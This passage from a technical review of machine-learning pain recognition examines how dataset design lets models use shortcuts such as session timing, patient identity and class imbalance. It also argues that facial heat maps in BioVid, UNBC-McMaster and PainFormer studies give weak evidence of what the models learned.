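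Balancing the classes does not stop a model from using features that change with the stimulus. When the heat rises, a volunteer may startle, turn towards the arm, hold their breath or become more alert. A steady 32°C causes none of these reactions, so a model could do well by detecting that something has just happened to the person. It might then give a high pain score to a patient whom a nurse has woken. Distinguishing level 4 from level 1 would be a stricter task because the volunteer notices the heat at both levels, although the stronger stimulus is probably also more startling.

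Reactions to pain can also continue into the painless clips. In *Pseudo-labeling based adaptations of pain domain classifiers*, Ricken, Gruss and colleagues (2025) used X-ITE, a dataset of heat and electrical pain from 134 volunteers. They took painless samples only from pauses after the weakest stimulus, which should keep any lingering reactions small.

### The opening minute of an AI4Pain session

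AI4Pain instead takes its painless samples from the first minute of each session, before any painful stimulation. In *Real-Time Pain Assessment from Electrodermal Activity Using Deep Learning*, Joseph, Ghahramani and Fernandez Rojas (2026) describe one 60-second baseline per person, followed by 12 weak and 12 strong stimulations of about 10 seconds each. They cut each baseline into 11 ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. The 65 people provide 715 painless samples, 780 with low pain and 780 with high pain.

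Anything that changes over the session could therefore separate the classes. Volunteers may slump in their chairs. The gel under a skin electrode may soak in and alter the reading, or a sensor may warm up. Someone who has already had several shocks is also likely to be tenser than someone still waiting for the first.

Clip length could also act as a shortcut. A program that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from every recording would space them almost four seconds apart in a 60-second baseline and about 0.6 seconds apart in a pain clip. The amount of movement between frames would then help a model distinguish baseline from pain. Joseph and colleagues' ten-second windows avoid this problem, but not the difference in timing.

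A model given only the elapsed time could classify 66% of the samples correctly, compared with about 33% by guessing. It would label everything in the first minute "no pain" and everything later "low pain", which would get 715 + 780 = 1,495 of the 2,275 samples right. It couldn't separate low from high pain, because the experimenters balanced the order of the intensities.

Joseph and colleagues reached 79.23% with a convolutional network that used skin conductance alone. Since that is well above 66%, their network must have picked up something about the strength of the stimulus. But timing may have contributed to the rest of its score. The researchers kept the slow trends in the signal because they thought these reflected longer-term arousal, so the network could use any drift.

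The network also ran live on 15 new people, with 73.14% accuracy. It classified most of the no-pain and low-pain samples correctly but often mistook high pain for low. A timing shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would a model that detects pain but has trouble grading it. The new sessions can't show which explanation is right because they used the same protocol and sensors.

In *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling*, Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on the 2026 edition, whose labels record the pain's location. Their best model recognised 78% of painless segments but assigned only about 43% of painful ones to the right place. They attribute the difficulty to the body's stress response, which is much the same wherever the pain is. That is plausible, but painless segments would also be easier to recognise if they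 came from a separate part of the session. The researchers describe 12 ten-second painless segments per person but don't say when in the session they recorded them.

Researchers can avoid most of the timing problem by taking painless samples from the rests between stimuli. Nguyen et al. (2025), in *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling*, mention this option, and their sample counts suggest that they used it. Their training set has 984 painless samples from 41 people, or 24 each, which matches the number of stimulations each person received. One minute of recording would provide only six separate ten-second clips.

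The extra samples create a different problem, however, because half of the clips in this version are painless. A model that always predicted "no pain" would score 50% on the three-class task. Published accuracies on AI4Pain are therefore hard to judge without the class counts. The organisers, Fernandez-Rojas and colleagues, reached 43.3% on the test set from brain signals and less from face video. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.00% from face video, the highest among the methods it compares. That is 23 points better than always predicting "no pain" if the three classes are equal in size, but only six points better if half the clips are painless.

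The useful information in these videos may not be tied to particular facial muscles. In the same paper, Gkikas, Fang and colleagues trained models on parts of the face and averaged three measures of performance. The whole face scored 42.06%, the top half 42.17%, the bottom half 42.66% and the top-left quarter 41.30%. Signs of pain may appear all over the face, but head movement, lighting and gradual changes in the skin would also be visible in any quarter of it. With scores this low, the models may not have learned much from any part.

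There seems to be no published test of whether timing separates the classes in AI4Pain. An easy test would be to train a model to distinguish the opening minute from later rests. Neither contains a stimulus, so success would show that the signals change over the session in ways a model can detect. The dataset's design doesn't rule out this shortcut, but nobody has yet shown that a particular model uses it.

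### Recognising the person instead of the pain

Rudovic, Pavlovic and Pantic point out that pain changed the UNBC-McMaster patients' faces only slightly, while the faces differed greatly from one patient to the next. A network may therefore learn to recognize the person more easily than the level of pain. Identity alone does not help predict pain in BioVid, but it can in UNBC-McMaster, because the patients did not all show the same amount of pain.

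Suppose 80% of one patient's frames are painful and only 10% of another's are. A model that recognises the two patients can label every frame of the first "pain" and every frame of the second "no pain". If the patients have the same number of frames, it will be right 85% of the time without using their expressions. This shortcut works only if the same patients appear in the training and test sets, a flaw known as identity leakage.

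*Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction* (Barua, Baygin and colleagues, 2022) summarises two earlier studies that suggest the size of the effect. Both used 204 photographs of 26 newborns. Accuracy was 100% when photographs of every infant were in both the training and test sets, and 90.2% when the test photographs were a separate, unseen set. The studies also processed the images differently, and the gap amounts to 20 photographs at most, so leakage may not explain all of it.

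The problem is more serious in Barua and colleagues' own experiment. They divided 10,852 UNBC-McMaster frames into ten groups at random, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. Their classifier finds the most similar training frame and copies its label. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the closest match will often be the same patient a moment earlier or later. The reported accuracy of 95.57% across four grades of PSPI may therefore indicate little about how well the method would work on a new patient. They used the same procedure on the database of spontaneous emotional expressions, so leakage may also have inflated that result.

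Splitting the data by patient produced a much lower score. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness, Generalizability, and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers*, Rau divided the UNBC-McMaster patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The best model had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with the average of 0.957 that Barua and colleagues reported. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the painful frames and raises few false alarms. Rau's models only had to detect pain, whereas Barua and colleagues' had to grade it, which is normally harder.

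### Few people and uneven classes

Splitting by patient does not remove every shortcut when there are only 25 patients. Suppose five of them account for most of the strong pain. If half of all people wear glasses, the chance that all five wear them or all five don't is 1 in 16. With a dozen independent traits that are equally common, the five will more likely than not match on at least one. A model that used that trait as a shortcut would then score well in leave-one-subject-out testing, because the patient left out would match the other four.

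The small number of patients also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Rau quotes an F1 of 0.55 for an earlier vision transformer, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The improvement to 0.59 is much smaller than that standard deviation.

Most frames in UNBC-McMaster are painless. To compensate, Barua and colleagues kept all the painful frames but only 2,483 of the painless ones, while Rau used painful frames more often during training. Rau also tried focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify, but F1 fell to 0.44. None of these methods adds new people, so training more often on the scarce painful frames also means training more often on the same few faces.

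MIntPAIN's classes are uneven because, according to *OpenAHBU*, every series of recordings contains a painless sequence but only one of the four pain levels. A program that always answered "no pain" would therefore be right about half the time on the five-level task, compared with 20% for random guessing.

An excess of painful examples can also make F1 scores misleading. Kyprakis and colleagues report an F1 of 0.815 for detecting pain in either place. Two thirds of their segments are painful, so calling every segment painful would give an F1 of 0.80. Their model was much better than that, even though the two scores are close. The published figures imply that it correctly identified 76% of painful segments and 78% of painless ones, whereas calling every segment painful would get all the painless ones wrong.

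### Carrying a model to another laboratory

Few researchers have tested their models on another laboratory's data. Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of adults in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)* and repeatedly found small datasets and a lack of external validation. One exception in their review is Heintz and colleagues' (2025) study of 503 surgical patients at several centres, which included external validation.

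Rau trained models on UNBC-McMaster and tested them on BioVid without further training. All of them were less accurate on BioVid, although Rau gives no figures for the drop. The models could have learned features peculiar to the shoulder patients in UNBC-McMaster, but the drop could also arise because UNBC-McMaster is labeled by facial expression and BioVid by stimulus level. Even a model that read facial expressions perfectly would have to guess for the 20 BioVid volunteers who did not react visibly. If it classified everyone else correctly, it would score about 89% on the usual two-class task.

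Cascella and colleagues list ErAS-Net, an attention-based model from 2025, with 98.8% accuracy for detecting pain on UNBC-McMaster and 78% on BioVid in a cross-dataset test. If ErAS-Net had no training on BioVid and the task was the usual one, it would have beaten PainFormer's result from colour video, which did involve training on BioVid. That would be remarkable, so the result needs checking to see whether ErAS-Net was trained on some BioVid data or was tested on a different task. The drop of about 21 points can't be used to measure shortcut use until that is clear.

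Even within one laboratory, a change from brief to prolonged pain can matter. Ricken and colleagues trained models on heart, muscle and skin signals from X-ITE's four- or five-second stimuli, then tested them on stimuli lasting a minute. The models distinguished the strongest pain from none with about 78% accuracy for electrical pain and 67% for heat. Letting the models assign provisional labels to the long recordings and learn from those labels raised accuracy to 80.4% and 70.0%, a gain of roughly six or seven recordings for each. Ricken and colleagues point out that people get used to heat over time, and that earlier models did worse on the end of a long stimulus than on its beginning. A model that relies on the reaction to a sudden onset would have the same difficulty. Pain in hospital often lasts for hours, so this weakness would matter there under either explanation.

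### Disgust, happiness and arousal

A model can also work on data from new laboratories and still respond to something other than pain. Disgust is the best-known source of confusion. Barua and colleagues cite an experiment by Weitz and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart pain, disgust and happiness using 14,322 images of faces. Even with this training, the network made many mistakes, with an F1 of 0.66. Most pain models are not trained to make these distinctions, because their painless examples show people at rest.

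Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, looked for differences between pain and disgust that people could understand. They used a program to derive explicit rules from videos of both, in which each muscle movement already had an action-unit code. One rule identifies pain when a lowered brow, raised cheeks and tightened eyelids all occur. Another requires brow lowering and eye closing to overlap in time. Finzel and colleagues conclude that such timing relations, which a heat map of a single frame cannot show, help to distinguish pain from disgust.

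An unwrinkled nose can reportedly distinguish pain from disgust, yet PSPI adds points for nose wrinkling. A model trained to predict PSPI is therefore rewarded for responding to a movement typical of disgust, and an attention map that highlights the nose would look reasonable to anyone checking it against the PSPI formula.

Body signals are even less specific to pain. Joseph and colleagues count skin conductance's sensitivity to stress and arousal as an advantage, but fear, excitement and sudden noises can also cause these. Neither the usual BioVid task nor AI4Pain has a separate class for people who are frightened or excited but not in pain, so training never penalises a model for treating arousal as pain. PainFormer could equally have reached its 88.99% from skin conductance by detecting pain or by detecting arousal, because the heat on their arm was the volunteers' only reason to be aroused.

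## What heat maps of ordinary face video show

Most papers that publish heat maps of colour video conclude from them that the model must have learned to recognise pain. They reason that the maps highlight the brow, eyes and mouth, which people move when they are in pain.

A heat map that highlights the moving parts of the face is some evidence that the model hasn't learned to rely on a collar, a strand of hair or the wall behind the patient. It could have done so, because the training labels don't mark which part of the picture matters. The evidence is stronger if the bright areas follow an expression as it develops, or if different parts of the model pick out different muscles. Researchers have published examples of both.

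However, few maps of a face could fail this test. The PSPI formula covers the brow, eyelids, cheeks, nose and upper lip, and descriptions of pain often add an open mouth. In a picture cropped to the face, a map can highlight little outside these areas.

### Measured accuracy, displayed maps

Sankoh, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Facial Pain Assessment Using Dual-Attention CNN*, trained a convolutional network to sort BioVid faces into five grades of pain. The network has two attention modules, one that weights places in the image and one that weights features. Its accuracy was 90.19% on a test set of new people and averaged 83.60% in cross-validation. With only one module, its accuracy was between 87% and 88%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, was 3.1 percentage points.

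The researchers made Grad-CAM images of example faces and wrote that these confirmed "clinically consistent and interpretable focus areas". They did not count how often the bright area fell on a pain-related muscle, or cover that area to see whether the prediction changed.

The paper also interprets its maps very generously. In faces with mild pain, the bright areas were near the muscles of the lower face. In painless faces they were on the forehead and around the eyes, and the paper treats both patterns as agreeing with clinical facial patterns. If either result counts as support, it is hard to think of a map that would have counted against the model. The paper prefers its own compact maps to a rival network's more diffuse ones, but a diffuse map would be correct if the rival really did use evidence from all over the face.

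The labels weaken the argument further. Sankoh and colleagues describe them as PSPI scores grouped into five classes, whereas BioVid's own labels record the heat setting. A network trained to reproduce PSPI scores has to use the facial areas in the PSPI formula, whether or not the person is in pain. PSPI labels would also help explain the high accuracy. Gkikas and Tsiknakis used the heat settings as labels and reached only 31.52% on five levels.

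Resolution also limits what such maps can show. The network reduces each 64-by-64-pixel face image to an 8-by-8 grid before classifying it. If the Grad-CAM images came from that grid, each square covers an eighth of the picture's width. That is fine enough to distinguish the mouth from the brow, but hardly a lowered brow from a tightened eyelid.

### Two maps of the same clip

The closest match between a map and individual muscles comes from Fiorentini and colleagues. Their video transformer takes four successive frames arranged in a square, and they examined one example that it classified correctly. The first frame had a PSPI score of 0 and the other three had scores of 10. In the last layer, one attention head's weights overlapped with the closed eyes, a second's with the lowered brow, and a third's with the tightened skin around the eyes. A fourth head's weights covered most of the face.

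When the researchers combined the heads, the highlighted regions depended on how they computed the map. The last layer's weights were strongest on the forehead and cheek. Attention rollout, which traces the weights back through all the layers, highlighted the inner brow, the corner of the lips and the cheek. Only the cheek appeared in both maps, although the model, frames and prediction were the same.

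Fiorentini and colleagues note that the regions in the rollout map are important in the literature on facial pain, and conclude that the model detects pain from the relevant facial actions. Someone with only the last-layer map would have had to explain the attention to the forehead. The lip corner supports their conclusion slightly less clearly, because the PSPI formula used to produce the labels ignores it. The model may have learned another sign of pain there, or it may have used something else in that patch.

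The way they prepared the images also makes a neat map more likely. They rotated every face to a frontal view and aligned it, so a given patch shows roughly the same facial feature in every patient. A model that always gave the most weight to the same patches would therefore produce anatomically sensible maps for everyone, including people who weren't in pain, and one correctly classified example can't rule out that the model works this way.

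Gkikas and Tsiknakis mapped a sequence, which is more informative. At the beginning of an expression, relevance fell on areas they call "arbitrary". As the pain progressed, relevance settled on regions that showed the reaction, tending towards the mouth and eyes. They also report finding no universal expression specific to pain in their maps.

A map that changes with the face is better evidence than one that stays the same, because a fixed preference for certain patches would not produce it. But the mouth and eyes also move when someone is startled. The maps also describe only the encoder, which processes one frame at a time. A second network combines up to 138 frames to predict the pain level, and the maps don't show which frames it relied on. The researchers had first trained the encoder on more than three million photographs of over 9,000 people's faces, so some of its focus on eyes and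 mouths may come from that earlier training rather than from training on pain.

### Closed eyes and visible teeth

The most thorough study of maps from face images, *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection* (Prajod, Huber and André, 2022), compares two pain models. Both started as copies of a convolutional network that recognised emotions. The researchers trained one copy to tell pain from no pain in the shoulder patients in UNBC-McMaster, whose pain they call clinical, and the other to do the same with the heat pain in BioVid, which they call experimental.

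To avoid near-duplicates, they kept only the first image when a UNBC-McMaster patient's PSPI score stayed the same for more than five frames. From BioVid they took the painless clips and those with the strongest heat, leaving out the 20 volunteers who had not reacted visibly. Four patients and 15 volunteers formed the test sets. They used the BioVid frame at four seconds because earlier work had found that faces start to react at about two seconds and react most at about four. This delay may also explain the "arbitrary" early maps of Gkikas and Tsiknakis, since a heat map has a brightest spot even when the face is at rest and has no expression to highlight.

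They then tested each model on both datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Painful images recognised | Painless images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | UNBC-McMaster | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| UNBC-McMaster | BioVid | 59% | 90% | 28% |
| BioVid | BioVid | 70% | 54% | 87% |
| BioVid | UNBC-McMaster | 67% | 61% | 80% |

The clinical model did better on its own dataset but badly on other data, mainly because it classified most pain-free BioVid faces as painful. The experimental model's score fell by only three points on other data.

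To find out why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. For each test image, they made a map with each model and subtracted one map from the other. The clinical model's maps showed more relevance around the eyes, especially closed ones, and the experimental model's maps showed more around the mouth, especially where teeth were visible.

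Besides inspecting the heat maps, the researchers tested whether each model had kept information about closed eyes and visible teeth. Annotators marked both features in every test image. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers to detect them from the numbers in each model's last pooling layer, just before its output layers. If a classifier succeeds, the model has kept that information. For closed eyes, the average F1 score was 81.6% with the clinical model's numbers and 78.4% with the experimental model's. For teeth, the scores were 73.5% and 82.5%, respectively. The same differences appeared when the researchers trained the models four more times.

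The result for teeth is more convincing, since the gap for closed eyes is only about three points. The researchers also checked their ideas on the same test images they got them from. A classifier that finds closed eyes in a model's numbers shows that the information is available, but doesn't show that the pain prediction depends on it.

Both findings make sense given the data. Prajod, Huber and André explain that the shoulder patients usually look at the camera and close their eyes when in pain, while some BioVid volunteers close their eyes even in painless clips. Eye closure also adds a point to the PSPI score. If any score above 0 counted as pain, as in the group's earlier work, every UNBC-McMaster frame coded with closed eyes was labelled as pain. An open mouth adds nothing to PSPI, so a frame showing one could still be labelled "no pain". About 90% of the images with visible teeth came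 from BioVid.

Closed eyes can explain only part of the clinical model's failure, though. About 20% of the painless BioVid test images showed closed eyes, but the model called 72% of all the painless images painful. Even if it got every closed-eyed face wrong, those faces would account for less than a third of its mistakes.

This is a serious problem for the argument from anatomy. In UNBC-McMaster, closed eyes predicted pain partly because of how those patients behaved in front of that camera, and the same cue misleads in a laboratory where people rest with their eyes shut. By the definition used here, it was at least partly a shortcut. A map that highlights the eyes still looks right to a clinician, because pain cues appear there too, and in UNBC-McMaster it even goes with good accuracy.

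Prajod, Huber and André conclude that users of models trained on these datasets should know about both biases. They also mention an earlier study by Dai and colleagues, in which convolutional networks did extremely well on UNBC-McMaster but classified every posed expression of pain as painless.

### Stable maps and failing models

People with cerebral palsy are a harder test because the condition can alter how the face moves. In *Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment in adults*, Sabater-Gárriz, Gaya-Morey and colleagues (2024) trained ten convolutional networks on 2,583 images of 285 people from UNBC-McMaster, MIntPAIN and the Delaware Pain Database, a collection of photographs. They then tested the networks on 109 images of adults with cerebral palsy, mostly filmed during injections or muscle stretching. A program had already replaced every background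 with plain white, so the networks could not use the background as a shortcut.

The maps come from LIME, which repeatedly hides random patches of an image and estimates each patch's importance from the changes in the prediction. Each result is an average of maps fitted to a standard face, so it describes a model's general behavior rather than its response to one chosen example.

The maps of four of the ten networks changed with the dataset. When three of them predicted "no pain", their maps emphasised the forehead in people with cerebral palsy but not in the original data. The fourth, ResNet50, relied on the centre of the face to recognise pain in the original data and on the lower face in the new images. The maps of the other six stayed roughly the same.

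The results don't support trusting those six networks more. The best network, InceptionV3, was right 62.67% of the time. Four others, AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and Xception, recognised 80% or more of the painful images but 20% or fewer of the painless ones. A network that labels 80% of both painful and painless faces as "pain" isn't separating them at all. Three of these four had stable maps. SilNet, whose map had moved to the forehead, was among the more balanced networks.

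Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues suspect that open mouths and exposed teeth caused the false alarms, since many people in the test images showed them and the networks may have linked them with pain during training. That would be much the same weakness as in the BioVid model. It would also explain how a map could stay on the mouth while the predictions became useless, because the network would still be relying on the mouth after it had stopped indicating pain.

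The researchers take the unchanged maps of their two best networks to suggest that people with and without cerebral palsy express pain in similar ways. They warn, though, that individual habits may have led to false positives. For instance, some people with cerebral palsy smile or laugh when they are in pain. The failing networks had equally steady maps, which is a reason to doubt the researchers' interpretation.

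### Comparing regions with numbers

Researchers can avoid choosing a flattering example by averaging maps or by measuring how much of the relevance falls in the expected part of the face. In *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020) trained a network on posed expressions to detect the action units involved in pain. They drew a box around the part of the face where each unit acts, made LRP maps of the correct detections and calculated the share of positive relevance inside the box.

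On the UNBC-McMaster videos, the share was 50% for a lowered brow, 69% for a wrinkled nose and 20% for a dropped jaw. In some images, the network correctly detected a lowered brow while concentrating on the white background at the bottom of the picture. Rieger and colleagues conclude that the network's decisions were not reasonable given what is known about faces.

That may be a bit harsh, because the shares mean little without the size of the boxes. If the brow box took up 15% of the picture, a share of 50% would be more than three times what an even spread of relevance would give. A more telling result in their figures is that the wrinkled nose had the best-placed maps on UNBC-McMaster, yet the network's F1 score for detecting it there was only 0.09. Well-placed relevance in the correct cases was almost no guide to how often the network was correct.

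*Understanding disagreement between humans and machines in XAI* (Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanation methods with human assessments of newborns' faces. Scores for whole facial regions were more stable than scores for single pixels, and the methods agreed more with each other at the region level. People and models both concentrated on the nose, mouth and eyes, and they agreed more on babies in pain than on babies who weren't. But at the pixel level, more faithful explanations could agree less with each other, so choosing the map that most other methods support may sacrifice some faithfulness.

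Researchers can also measure how well each facial region predicts pain without using a heat map. Heiderich and Thomaz, in *Reconhecimento automatizado da dor por movimentos faciais de recém-nascidos*, divided newborns' faces into regions and classified the movement in each. Across four datasets, the most reliable sign of pain was the deepening of the fold that runs from the nose to the corner of the mouth.

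In *Explainable automated pain recognition in cats*, Feighelstein, Henze and colleagues (2023) tested two types of model on photographs of 84 cats at a veterinary hospital, one per cat. Half the cats were in pain, according to a behavioural scale and their medical records. One type of model used the positions of 48 landmarks that people had marked on each face, and its best version was right 77.5% of the time. The other, a deep network that used the image itself, was right 65.1% of the time.

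The researchers made Grad-CAM heat maps for the deep network and averaged the heat-map values in each region of the face. They also trained new networks on images that showed only one region, or everything except that region. In this comparison, the network trained on the whole face scored 63.6%.

| Region | Average heat (ears = 1) | Accuracy with this region alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
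| Ears | 1.00 | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| Eyes | 3.48 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| Nose and mouth | 3.97 | 61.1% | 57.1% |

The nose and mouth ranked highest by every measure, and the landmark models gave the same result. The heat maps highlighted the eyes almost as strongly as the mouth, but a network that saw only the eyes did little better than guessing. A network that saw only the ears, which were weakly highlighted, did about as well as one that saw only the mouth. The better landmark model reached 70% from the eyes alone, so they did contain useful information.

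These differences shouldn't carry too much weight, because the gap between ears and eyes amounts to seven of the 84 cats. The researchers also trained a new network for each row, so the accuracies show how much useful information a region contains, not how much of it the original network used. Still, a reader going by the heat alone would have confidently ranked the eyes far above the ears, and the accuracies don't support that ranking.

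The ranking also does not seem to reflect how cats in particular show pain. Earlier research found that people scoring pain from cats' faces judged the ears more consistently than the eyes. Feighelstein and colleagues suspect that the ears varied too much across the breeds in their dataset for their models. *A segment-based framework for explainability in animal affective computing* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) later found that the eye area was the most important for classifiers of cat pain, horse pain and dog emotions.

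### The missing control

Face-recognition models also use the eyes, nose and mouth, because these differ between people, and emotion-recognition models use them because they move. Either kind of model might highlight these features in a video of a patient in pain, even if it was never trained on pain labels. If the pain model's heat map doesn't differ from theirs, a bright area over the brow shows only that the model responds to faces.

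*A Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions* (2017) found that the features a network had learned from emotion labels correlated strongly with action units. With a new output layer, the network could also detect most individual action units accurately. A network trained only on emotions could therefore produce a map that follows the muscles in the PSPI formula.

Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, made heat maps for the network mentioned earlier that often confused pain, disgust and happiness. It classified 28% of happy faces as showing pain. In the LRP maps, the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to both "happiness" and "pain". The maps differed only slightly; for example, those for pain had more negative relevance around the nostrils and below the eyebrows. Weitz and colleagues concluded that people can't clearly tell the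 classes apart by looking at such maps.

Their LIME maps also marked part of the neck, areas outside the face and, in a UNBC-McMaster patient, some hair as evidence for pain. The pain frames and the emotion frames came from different parts of BioVid, so differences between the recordings may have helped the network tell them apart.

Prajod, Schiller and colleagues (2021) came closest to the missing control in *Do Deep Neural Networks Forget Facial Action Units?*. They turned an emotion recogniser into six pain models by allowing different numbers of its five blocks of layers to change. In one, they kept all five blocks fixed and trained only new output layers on pain. Its average F1 score on four unseen UNBC-McMaster patients was 0.81, compared with 0.83 when the whole network could change and 0.86 for the best of the six. Pain training raised the share of painful frames the network found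 from 54% to 71%, but most of the performance came from features learned from emotions.

The researchers then gave new emotion output layers to both the network fully retrained on pain and the unchanged one, and made heat maps from each for the same image and emotion. The maps often looked identical, but subtracting them revealed small differences at the dimples and upper eyelids. Dimple movements matter for contempt and upper-eyelid movements for surprise, but neither matters for pain. Linear classifiers confirmed that the pain-trained network had lost a little information about both, with F1 falling 1.7 points for dimples and 0.5 for raised eyelids.

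These maps show that completely retraining a network on pain can leave its printed heat maps looking the same to a reader. They explain predictions of emotions, however, so maps for "pain" might still differ between the two networks.

The same models would allow a direct comparison, because both the fully retrained network and the one with unchanged emotion features and a new pain output can produce a map for "pain". Researchers could map both networks on every test frame, painful and painless, subtract one map from the other and add up the differences by region. If the retrained network puts more relevance on the brow and eyelids, and does so mainly when those muscles move, the map contains some evidence of what pain training added. If the difference is close to zero everywhere, the model already highlighted the brow before it was trained on patients.

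## What PainFormer's thermal and depth maps show

PainFormer's attention maps come from its encoder, the network that turns each frame into a list of numbers. Gkikas and colleagues report that they finished training the encoder before they used any pain data, then trained a second network to recognise pain from the encoder's output. The maps would therefore be the same before and after pain training, and the map they attributed to temperature comes from a network that had not been trained on pain labels.

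### Two networks with separate training

The encoder learned 14 tasks at once from 10.9 million samples. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data* (Gkikas, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes PainFormer, lists the datasets, which fall into three groups.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people from images of their faces | 7 | 8.39 million | 76.6% |
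| Recognising the emotion on a face | 4 | 0.43 million | 3.9% |
| Classifying signals from the brain, muscles and heart | 3 | 2.14 million | 19.5% |

More than three quarters of the encoder's training samples were for telling people apart, and fewer than one in 25 involved facial expressions. The emotion tasks may have had an influence larger than their share of the samples, because training also adjusted how much each task's errors counted.

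The encoder has 22 layers, arranged in four stages. Eighteen are attention layers. The other four, all in the first two stages, are spectral layers, which mix information by means of the Fourier transform. The transform rewrites the grid of tokens as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. A spectral layer multiplies each pattern by a number learned in training and then converts the result back into a grid:

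new tokens = F⁻¹(K ⊙ F(tokens))

F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ is its inverse, K contains the learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each wave pattern spans the whole image, so strengthening one changes every token. Information about the mouth can therefore reach a token on the forehead in a single layer.

For the pain task, the already trained encoder produces 160 numbers per frame, or 22,080 for a 138-frame BioVid clip. The second network, a transformer called the Embedding-Mixer, learns from the pain labels how to use these numbers. It receives the whole clip, so it can respond to changes between frames.

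Besides colour video, Gkikas and colleagues tested thermal and depth versions of the same BioVid clips. Neither version was recorded with a special camera. For the depth version, a model called Depth Anything used only the colour frames to estimate how far away each point was. The accuracies below are for distinguishing the strongest pain from no pain, with leave-one-subject-out testing. For results that use more than one kind of video, the researchers combined the separate decisions from each kind.

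| Video | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour | 76.29% |
| Synthetic thermal | 71.55% |
| Estimated depth | 71.67% |
| Colour and thermal | 75.66% |
| Colour and depth | 75.53% |
| Thermal and depth | 73.02% |
| All three | 76.55% |

All of these are well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the thermal and depth frames contain information that helps to recognise pain in this dataset.

### How coarse the maps are

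Gkikas made the maps by enlarging attention weights from the encoder's last stage to the size of the frame. That stage has three layers of 16 heads each, so it produces 48 tables of weights per frame. The thesis does not specify how Gkikas turned these into one map. The encoder as described also has no classification token, so there is no obvious row to pick from each table.

The size of the grid is unclear too. According to the thesis, the encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and halves the resolution after each stage. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels would start as a grid of 14 by 14 cells and shrink to 7 by 7, then about 4 by 4, and finally about 2 by 2, where each cell would cover a quarter of the face.

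A finer grid is more likely, because PainFormer closely resembles the general-purpose image model in *SpectFormer* (Patro, Namboodiri and Agneeswaran, 2023). The mid-sized version of that model has as many layers and attention heads as PainFormer in every stage. Its tokens are the same size too, except in the last stage, where they hold 512 numbers instead of PainFormer's 160. But it starts with cells of 4 by 4 pixels, so its grid shrinks from 56 by 56 cells to 7 by 7 after three halvings.

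PainFormer's operation count supports the 7 by 7 grid. Patro and colleagues report 6.3 billion operations per image for their model, and Gkikas reports 5.82 billion for PainFormer. Making the last stage's tokens smaller would save roughly 0.4 billion operations, most of the difference. If PainFormer started with 16-pixel patches, it would have a sixteenth as many cells at every stage, and the total should be nearer 0.4 billion than 5.82 billion.

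The colour map also fits poorly with a 2 by 2 grid. It highlights the area between the eyebrows and, less strongly, the chin, both on the midline of the face. Enlarging a map only blends neighbouring cells, so a grid with two columns could produce a bright corner or band, but not two separate spots in the middle.

Even in a 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide, or about two centimetres if the crop shows 15 centimetres of face. A single cell could contain the inner ends of both eyebrows and the top of the nose. A bright spot there would not show whether the brow was lowered (AU4) or the nose wrinkled (AU9), or whether either muscle had moved at all.

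By the last stage, four spectral layers and 15 attention layers have also mixed the contents of the cells. Attention rollout can't easily trace the weights back to the original patches, because the spectral layers have no attention weights.

### What the researchers concluded

Gkikas relates the areas highlighted in the colour frame's attention map to facial expressions of pain. In the thermal frame, attention fell on bright areas around the eyes and mouth, and he concludes that "temperature variations rather than facial expressions drive the model's attention". In the depth frame, attention ran across the eye region, with a little at the lower left and right edges. He interprets this as attention to differences in depth, including those of body parts outside the face, and sees it as a sign of "a nuanced understanding" of depth.

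These interpretations don't follow a single rule. The eyes and the sides of the mouth also move in pain, so if the colour map had highlighted them, that would probably have counted as evidence of attention to expression.

The word "variations" could also mislead. A single thermal frame can show that some parts of a face appear warmer than others, but this may be equally true when the person is comfortable.

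In discussing the results, Gkikas goes further and claims that PainFormer consistently focuses on areas that indicate pain, whatever the input. But he cautions that the influence of the encoder's earlier training on particular areas needs more investigation. He had already suggested that influence as a possible reason for an unexpected map of a muscle signal. It could explain the thermal map at least as well, because the earlier training included thermal images of faces.

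### Thermal frames made from colour video

A more basic problem with the temperature explanation is that nobody measured the temperature of these faces. Gkikas and Tsiknakis (2024), in *Synthetic Thermal and RGB Videos for Automatic Pain Assessment*, describe generating the thermal frames with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN).

A GAN consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator takes a colour frame and produces an image that resembles a thermal photograph. The discriminator takes a colour frame paired with a thermal frame, either real or generated, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the thermal frame is to be real. Training adjusts the two networks in opposite directions on the same quantity:

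min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

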